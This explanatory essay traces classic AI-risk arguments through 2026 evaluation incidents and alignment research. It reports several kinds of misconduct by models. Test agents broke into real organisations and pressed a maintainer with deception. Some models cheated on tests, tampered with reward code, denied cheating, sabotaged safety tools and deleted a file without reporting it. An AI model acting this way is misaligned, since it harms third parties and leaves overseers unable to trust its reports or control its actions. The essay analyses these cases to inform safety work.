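AI developers mostly did not try to keep their models in a box. In 2023 Microsoft put a language model into its Bing search engine, and OpenAI released plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services. Developers later sold agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Customers had little use for an assistant that could not look anything up. Yudkowsky, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, recalls that in the days of thought experiments, optimists could still claim that nobody would be foolish enough to connect an AI directly to the internet.

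The games had led people to expect a guard who gives in after a long argument. In practice there was usually no guard, because access was part of the product. The argument against boxes may even have done some harm, because people who accept that no box can hold a superintelligence may lose interest in boxes for weaker systems, where Chalmers thought they would help. It is impossible to know whether a stronger campaign for isolation would have delayed the connected products, given how much money companies could make from them.

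### The tests of 2026

Developers continued to use isolation mainly for testing. They gave a model hacking challenges in simulated networks to find out whether it could help criminals break into computers. They usually switched off or reduced the safeguards that would make it refuse, because a low score might otherwise mean only that the safeguards were working.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in such a test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released, all with reduced refusals. *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (Huckins, 2026) explains that the agents were stuck on a test and were looking for its solutions. Fortune (2026) reported that the unreleased model had also escaped from isolated environments in other tests, without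 entering another company's systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, and they decided the test did not need to stop. It also reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded models for similar cheating, a form of reward hacking.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

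All six runs took place in environments built by a contractor, Irregular. The model had to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the simulation was connected to the internet by mistake, and neither company had noticed. The models had their ordinary safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to released models.

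The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against reading much into this because the three incidents were not designed as a comparison.

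On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents attempting a hacking challenge had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

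AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access, so nothing escaped from a box. Some instructions wrongly implied that the challenge could not be solved within the rules, but this cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, because they also went beyond the task in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 and Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 measure different things. AISI examined one difficult challenge with an open connection, while Anthropic searched a large collection of runs for any in which a model had got through.

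| | Connection to the outside | Who was in a position to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI-box game | One text channel | A gatekeeper who knew the danger |
| OpenAI | Meant to be closed | Staff who saw an alert and let the test continue |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Nobody was watching closely enough to notice |
| AISI | Open on purpose | A security team that noticed afterwards |

In the most serious AISI case, an agent used deception to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve a harmful change, and the maintainer refused. The maintainer was in effect a human gatekeeper resisting an AI's persuasion, but had never agreed to guard anything. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempt from succeeding. One alert person's refusal is also weak evidence about what a far more persuasive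 system could do.

### Testing before anyone knows the danger

In the thought experiment, people build the box because they know what is inside. The 2026 tests were part of finding out what a model could do. Anthropic explains that it tests a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". This is circular, because testers need to know how capable a model is to decide how strong its box should be, but they can't know that until they test it.

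People setting up a test environment can start from what earlier models did, but that evidence goes out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with previous generations and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Anthropic notes that a simulated network can look harmless because nothing inside it is real. The danger came from the agent, which could do damage even though the simulation held no secrets to steal.

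Testing also removes several protections at once. A released model is normally trained to refuse harmful requests, and outside filters back up that training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful action gets past each of these 1% of the time, and past a test environment's isolation 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If testers switch off the filters and tell the model that its targets are imaginary, so that its training no longer holds it back, only the isolation remains, and the rate rises to one in a hundred. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its incidents.

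There was still good reason to test the models. Without tests, developers would have released them knowing less about what they could do, and perhaps learned about it from criminals. The tests also exposed weaknesses while the damage was still limited. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. But such corrections depend on somebody noticing the failure, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August, through a later and much larger search.

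### Did the old argument predict this?

ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) called the OpenAI disclosure a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had long warned about losing control of AI. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, called it a warning shot and a reason not to make the models smarter. Defenders of the thought experiment can reply to complaints about its realism that its assumptions favored containment. It assumed a perfect seal and an alert guard, and still concluded that the AI would get out. Real boxes had worse seals and less attentive guards, and models well short of the imagined superintelligence got out.

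That is a good reply in OpenAI's case, since OpenAI had tried to isolate its models and failed. The other two cases support it less. Anthropic's environment was already open, and AISI had never meant to close its own, so neither case is much evidence about whether a properly closed box would hold. They are better evidence that organisations under ordinary working conditions do not reliably build one. No one could have predicted that from the thought experiment, because it starts with the box already built. Someone who used it to set priorities might have trained gatekeepers to resist clever arguments and neglected to check the network connections.

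People also disagree about how much the incidents reveal about the models' aims. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasises human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies scheming by AI models, is more worried. Agents from several developers repeatedly took routes that their operators had not authorised, even though all of these developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. The two views are compatible, because a model can do the task it was given and still be too willing to ignore limits on how it does it.

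In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and set-up around the model). It had seen no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the models had been misinformed about where they were. This explanation fits the research model, which stopped when it realised the truth, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model carried on after recognising that the target was real. In two runs, it did so on the grounds that the company must be part of the exercise.

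The company returned to the question in September. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company's new assessment contradicts its July explanation and includes evidence that the models' reasoning was biased. If a model tends to decide that it is in a simulation whenever that belief lets it finish the task, correcting the network connection will not be enough. The model might also decide that it is in a simulation while doing real work for a customer.

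## Supposing we have the right utility function, 2003 to 2026

Early writers on alignment asked what goal a superintelligence should have, because one that aimed only at what was good for people would hardly need to be contained. Their thought experiments often assumed that the machine would pursue exactly the goal its programmers wrote into it.

This picture of a goal comes from decision theory. An ideal agent has a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and it picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

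EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a. Anything U leaves out affects the choice only where it helps or hinders something U includes.

### Paperclips and the outcome pump

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

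An example with invented numbers shows why the machine would resist having its goal changed. Suppose it expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only a million if its makers change the goal. If it thinks there is a 50% chance they will, letting them decide yields about 500 million paperclips on average. Resisting yields about 900 million if it works 90% of the time. The calculation includes the makers only through their effect on paperclips, so the machine can reach this conclusion without hating them.

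Bostrom thought that a well-meaning team might build a paperclip machine by making a big mistake in its goal system. His remedy was to give the machine a friendly top goal, which it would protect for the same reason the paperclip machine protects its own. He took this as a reason to build superintelligence with an explicit, clearly identified goal. The programmers would not always have to define that goal in detail, since they could ask the machine to help work out what they meant.

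Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), described a wish-granting device with no mind at all. His outcome pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user gives each outcome o a reset probability r(o). A future that ends in a reset never happens, so the chances of the different outcomes become:

P′(o) = P(o) × (1 − r(o)) / Σ P(o′) × (1 − r(o′))

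With a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin lands tails 99 times out of 100.

In the story, your mother is stuck in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair outside. The pump does not take instructions in English, but it can match a photograph. You show it her picture and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

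The formula explains this result. Suppose that without the pump, a rescuer would carry her out in 10% of futures and an explosion would throw her out in 0.01%, making a rescue a thousand times likelier. Because the explosion moves her further, the pump is more likely to keep a future with an explosion than one with a rescue. If it is ten thousand times more likely to do so, the explosion ends up ten times likelier than the rescue.

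The pump also has a regret button, and its makers have set the pump to avoid futures in which the user presses the button. As you reach for it, a burning beam falls on you. If you forbid explosions and try again, your mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A description of everything a person would object to is finite but very long.

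In both stories the machine works perfectly, but people ask it for the wrong thing. This invites the if-only argument that we would be safe if only we could write the right utility function. Bostrom's paper comes close to making it. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the pump supports one step of a larger argument, about how much an AI would have to value, and was never about what an AI could understand. But the if-only argument assumes a machine into which people can write a goal, and the main path to powerful AI did not produce such a machine.

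### What training selects

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model. Developers supply a reward instead, and in the simplest form of reinforcement learning each answer changes the model's parameters by:

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α is a small step size, R is the reward and π is the probability that the model gives this answer. ∇ marks the direction in which the parameters must move to make the answer more probable. The reward only determines how far they move, and the formula contains no information about what the reward was for.

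Two networks could behave identically in every training situation even though one pursues what the designers wanted and the other pursues something that always coincided with it in training. Both would earn the same reward, so training would not favor the first. Which one emerges depends on which goal a network learns more easily. The difference would show in their behavior only when the two goals conflict, and people may be relying on the model by then.

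Evan Hubinger and four colleagues introduced the vocabulary for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). For a trained network that searches for ways to reach a goal, they divided the designers' task into outer alignment, which means choosing a reward that matches what the designers want, and inner alignment, which means ending up with a network whose own goal matches that reward. Inner alignment can fail, as it did when evolution selected people for leaving descendants and they still invented contraception. The paper's most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which the network scores well in training so that nobody changes its goal before it can act freely.

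This was theory in 2019, but Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simple case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it hadn't learned the intended goal of reaching the coin.

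The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore the coin and run right, because running right then sometimes earned nothing. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which two goals they needed to separate. The developers of a general-purpose assistant would have to guess which of many accidental regularities the model had picked up.

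Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind collected further cases in a 2022 paper subtitled *Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals*. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed it and received penalties. In another case, the researchers gave a language model examples of arithmetic problems in which it first had to ask the user for missing values. When a problem had no missing values, the model still asked an unnecessary question.

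Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that an agent trained on reward does not necessarily want reward. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the training strengthens habits concerning them. The robot might or might not also come to care about the button. On Turner's view, people who picture a machine seizing its own reward button are making the assumption behind the paperclip story, that a machine comes to want whatever its designers wrote down.

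Researchers have since found a way to test how far a model does pursue reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in the Python language) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy wrote list comprehensions:

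grader gap = rate in the first copy − rate in the second copy

If one copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points, and the model is following the grader's preference. If the documents only make list comprehensions more salient to the model, both rates rise and the gap stays at zero.

The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap grew during the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but made little difference for the early version.

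These results come from one run, and they don't refute Turner. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The results do show that the grading process can become one of the things a model aims at. In one evaluation, a late version answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, after noticing stray data suggesting that a grader favored even ones.

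### When training made models worse

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported a mistake that spread beyond the training task, unlike that of an agent that runs past a coin. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

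A control experiment used the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That training did not produce the broader misconduct, which suggests that the misconduct depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but writing them for a class on request is not a sign of that.

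Even data with no visible wrongdoing can carry the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers took a model fine-tuned on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model became misaligned too. A developer who inspects such a dataset for bad content would find nothing to remove.

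Betley's team had chosen bad data deliberately, but reward hacking arises in ordinary training, and developers also worried that it might grow into something worse. In 2024, Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious ways to game their rewards, starting with flattery. In 45 of 32,768 trials in a final environment, a model altered the code that computed its reward, although nobody had trained it to do so. This was rare, but a model without the training in gaming rewards never did it in 100,000 trials.

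In November 2025 the company moved to environments it had used to train real Claude models. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues describe the work in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a signal that reported success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks they knew were vulnerable to this kind of cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores worsened on every measure of misalignment, though the training hadn't targeted any of them.

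The model's misbehavior extended well beyond programming tests. When asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses. When the researchers gave it a realistic coding job from their own safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model built a weaker tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, which would make the problem harder to spot.

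The researchers had introduced the cheating methods and picked the vulnerable tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary training run goes wrong. They do make it plausible that such a run could go wrong, since no one had rewarded the model for deceit or sabotage.

The researchers reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90% by adding a line to the training prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting, although it still cheated in nearly every case. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating increased the misalignment, as The Decoder's title indicates. Betley's security class suggests a likely explanation. If a model earns reward by cheating after someone has told it not to, training strengthens whatever in the network goes with defying instructions, but a model that cheats with permission isn't defying any.

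Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting. A separate study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found an even stronger effect with demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning. After training on examples of cheating paired with prompts that requested it, a model did not cheat when the prompts were removed.

Descriptions of a model's character can also matter. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. Depending on the texts, the models then cheated more or less than before. The researchers call this work preliminary, but if it holds up, what people write about misbehaving AI becomes part of the path, since later models may learn from it.

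In these experiments, the same reward for the same behaviour led to quite different models depending on a sentence in the prompt. This doesn't fit the paperclip story, in which programmers install a bad goal once and the machine pursues it faithfully. A researcher with a correct utility function on paper would still not have known to add that sentence.

### How often released models cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public comparison of cheating by AI agents. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software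 files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Rates vary widely even within one company, with Google's models ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. The table doesn't show which differences in training are responsible. In its later assessment of the 2026 test incidents, Anthropic hypothesizes that updated training environments caused the decline in its own models' biased reasoning.

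Results on harder tasks are less reassuring. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). In the same month the security firm Dreadnode published a larger audit, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), covering 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. The models appeared to pass 41.5% of the time, but removing the cheated passes lowered the figure to 26.1%. They had cheated by looking up published solutions or reading the answers from files in the test system.

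Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got passes by cheating. In four, instructions against cheating increased it, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test system. So a plain prohibition helps a good deal when someone uses a finished model, even though Anthropic found that prohibitions during training could backfire.

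A rate of 0.8% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra has little tendency to cheat, or that it detects situations in which somebody might be checking. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which rules out memorised answers but not a model inferring that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may score highly on alignment tests for this reason. Distinguishing the two explanations requires something like their paired copies, or examining the model's internals.

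### The wish that machines came to understand

The path to powerful AI also removed a difficulty that the outcome pump seemed to reveal. The pump contained no description of what a mother is, and a programmer in 2007 had no practical way to write down everything that matters about one. Language models gained a good working knowledge of these things from pretraining on human writing, without anyone having to list them. A modern chatbot can tell you that blowing up the building is a bad way to rescue someone, and will raise objections you had not thought of.

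In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger more optimistic. An instruction can fail because it does not capture what the speaker wants, or because the listener does not want to obey. Barnett read their earlier work as treating both problems as hard, and thought GPT-4 had made the first much easier.

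Barnett's evidence included a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

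His claim was narrower than many readers took it to be. He agreed that nobody at Yudkowsky's institute had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But an AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gives its judgements openly when asked. He argued that a program could soon describe an outcome to such a model, ask how good it was, and use the reply as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer.

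Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Barnett's essay that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He had always thought the hard part was shaping what a machine prefers. In his view, the complexity of wishes mattered because the machine had to end up preferring something complicated, which is easy to get slightly wrong. Bensinger likewise denied that better language understanding solved a major part of the problem, and asked for concrete ways it would help people handle a superintelligence.

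Another participant summed up Barnett's side, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. It said that if values are complex, a short instruction cannot contain them, but it can now point to them by saying to call GPT and ask what is good. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and does not know the situation, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

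The dispute is clearer in terms of description length. K(V) is the length of the shortest complete description of human values, and K(V | M) is the length of the description still needed by a system that already contains a model M of the world. The outcome pump starts with almost nothing, so its user has to supply nearly the whole description. For a language model, K(V | M) may be quite small. But one commenter pointed out that training still has to find human values among all the other goals the model could represent, many of which also have short descriptions.

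Pretraining made the right goal easier to point to, but it did the same for some wrong goals, such as "do what the grader rewards". The CoinRun agent could not have aimed to please its grader, because nothing in its small world would have taught it that graders exist. A model that has read much of the internet knows about graders, training runs and tests.

It also made new remedies possible, which partly answers Bensinger's request. Inoculation prompting works only on a system that understands the difference between cheating with and without permission, whereas no written instruction could have corrected the CoinRun agent. Another commenter on Barnett's essay suggested making AI systems think in written language that people can read, and developers have since built models that write out their reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking* cautions that this written reasoning often does not match what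 the models then do.

Barnett seems right about the narrow question of whether people can tell a machine what they want, and the outcome pump has lost most of its force as an argument that they cannot. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues, whom Barnett quotes, conceded that neither they nor Yudkowsky had expected such language ability so early. But the agent that deleted another team's file behaved much like Mickey's broom, even though it could almost certainly have explained what was wrong with doing so. Developers have since made such behavior rare in the best models by working on training rather than by finding a better definition of the goal.

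### Whether current models are evidence

All of these findings concern systems well short of the superintelligence in the original argument. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 essay, argues that good behaviour in language models should therefore not reassure anyone. The classic worries apply to agents that, like people, plan privately over long periods and steer the world towards their goals. If language models can't do this, that is why they are harmless. Developers are trying to give them this ability, and when they succeed, the classic worries will apply in full.

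Critics replied that AI systems no smarter than people could still transform research, including alignment research, because they would be fast and cheap. Some also thought that powerful agents might do their serious planning in readable text, which would make it hard for them to scheme unnoticed. One critic put the chance of something like this at around 15%, and another thought it was much higher. The essay's author conceded that the title might have been too strong, but mostly stood by the argument.

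The essay described language models as safe at any scale, at least with respect to extinction, and expected them never to make major discoveries by themselves. They have since become far more capable researchers than it expected, and some have broken into real organisations during tests. Evidence from language models is therefore more relevant to the older arguments than the essay allowed, and it now includes sabotage and broken promises as well as polite answers to questions about burning buildings.

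Its warning about relying on old safety conclusions has held up better. The essay describes a hypothetical researcher who correctly concludes that one kind of AI is safe, makes what seems like a small change to the design, and wrongly applies the same conclusion to the new system. The UK AI Security Institute's outdated judgment about internet access in its tests was a small example of this. Reward-seeking increased between two versions of o3 from the same training run, so a safety result may not hold even for the next version of the same model.

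## Supposing that superintelligence arrives in an unchanged world, 2008 to 2026

Developers need time to notice that an old safety result no longer holds. How much time they get depends on how quickly AI improves and how many projects improve together. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* debating whether a single project could leap so far ahead that it could take over the world.

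Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). The company develops tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the best ones to itself and uses each improved set to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

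The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought the project fell short because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

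Yudkowsky thought the rise of human intelligence was a better comparison than any company. He believed intelligence came mostly from a few deep insights about how to design a mind, so an AI that passed a certain point could keep improving itself and would soon approach the limits of its hardware. He did not insist that this would take only a week, since his argument worked equally well if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI after one year, they might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

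Hanson mainly doubted that the feedback would be strong enough. In a real economy dozens of factors speed one another up, and the usual result is still steady exponential growth. An explosion needs a feedback loop much stronger than everything that slows it down. As an invented example, suppose each gain in an AI's ability lets it produce a further gain r times as large. If r is 0.9, the gains shrink and add up to only ten times the first one, whereas if r is 1.1, every gain is bigger than the last. Hanson thought a runaway improbable, but he agreed that somebody should be working on the possibility.

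In a public debate in 2011, Yudkowsky summed up his picture with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team much like those of the time finds some new insights, combines them with what others have published, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The rest of the world need not have changed much before then.

### What Garfinkel found in the background

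Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, once found the classic arguments convincing. By 2020 he had three objections to them, which he set out in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

Garfinkel's first objection was that the brain in a box scenario combines two claims. The first is that AI remains narrow and changes little until somebody develops, within perhaps a month or even a day, a single system about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. The second is that this system then quickly becomes far more capable than anyone. People had argued at length about the second claim but mostly took the first for granted. Garfinkel could recall nothing in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that directly defended it.

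Garfinkel thought it more likely that AI systems would take over more tasks each year while also becoming more general and more independent. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already be better than people at most things, and many other powerful systems would be in use. People would have some warning. He compared this with climate change, which governments have handled badly but would have handled worse if it had happened overnight. Dangerous tendencies would also show up first in weak systems. In one simulation, for example, a robot gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be handling the object when it wasn't.

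Garfinkel's second objection was to the idea that developers first build an intelligent machine and then have to choose its goal before a deadline. He gave the example of a robot that cleans houses. If its developers reward it only for removing dust, it will throw away dusty valuables and rip open the sofa. They cannot write a line of code that identifies which objects are rubbish, so they need alignment techniques that teach the robot from human feedback or demonstrations. Without these techniques, they cannot build a robot that people would consider capable or want to buy. Because alignment work helps make AI useful, capable AI is less likely to arrive before anyone has done that work.

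The third objection was to the argument that most possible goals would lead a powerful machine to do terrible things. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but that is no reason to expect open windows on the next airliner. The process that produces a technology determines which possible designs people end up with.

Garfinkel had a related complaint about the paperclip maximiser and similar stories, which even the people who tell them agree are unrealistic. In these stories, a machine typically receives an English sentence and carries it out skilfully but without common sense. Garfinkel accepted that such a machine was possible in principle, but he could not work out what step in real AI development it represented. If developers train a system on examples of people responding to requests, it will learn the ordinary meaning of those requests, because the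 people in the examples did not take them literally.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, made a similar point about values. Yudkowsky had argued that omitting a single item, such as boredom, from a machine's values could produce a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that people leave things out when they write a list from memory, just as a child may draw a face without a nose. AI systems that learn faces from examples hardly ever omit the nose. She made an exception for a model that only pretends to have learned the right values.

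The development of language models has largely supported the second objection. Companies needed reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn text predictors into assistants that people would pay for. But commercial pressure only produces as much alignment as customers notice and demand. Garfinkel recognized this gap and called it an "unhappy valley", giving the example of an AI that plans cities well enough for people to use it, but with flaws too subtle for them to detect. Coding agents that do good work but sometimes cheat without telling the user already fit this description.

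### The machines that come first

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected to the assumption of an unchanged world three years earlier, in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). In the film *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man who picks up a printed newspaper. Hollywood often adds one invention and leaves everything else alone, and Brooks thought that people who fear superintelligence do the same. Long before any machine wanted to get rid of us, he wrote, there would be less intelligent and less belligerent machines, and before those, grumpy or annoying ones. People would adapt both the machines and the world along the way.

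Brooks was right that many weaker systems would come first. But he also expected progress to be slow, and his examples are now out of date. He wrote that a program able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a three-month-old could play. Chatbots could answer that within about six years. Even if AI passes through every intermediate stage, people can still have little time at each one.

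According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. Christiano became the best-known defender of gradual progress, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

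Eric Drexler, a colleague of Garfinkel's, questioned whether one general system would dominate. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described a future in which many specialised AI services share the work. As Garfinkel summarised the case, it was easier to build a program that played one Atari game well than one that played them all, and growing economies tend to divide labour more finely. People worried about safety would also have a reason to prefer narrow systems. But companies found that a single language model trained on a huge range of text could write, program and do mathematics, and they sold it for all these purposes. Drexler's picture is closer to how people use these models, which they run as large numbers of separate agents, each with a limited job.

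In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on what happens after AI methods are invented. New methods have to become useful products, and then organisations have to change how they operate. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They also use this slow process to answer the paperclip story. If a robot broke traffic laws or stole paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

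That answer works well if a machine can't hide its faults, but less well if it behaves properly during its trial period in order to be given more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve during development and use, so a lot depends on whether developers catch it in time.

### A different kind of AI

All these replies assume that superintelligence will grow out of the systems people already use. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a very different kind of AI could do so suddenly.

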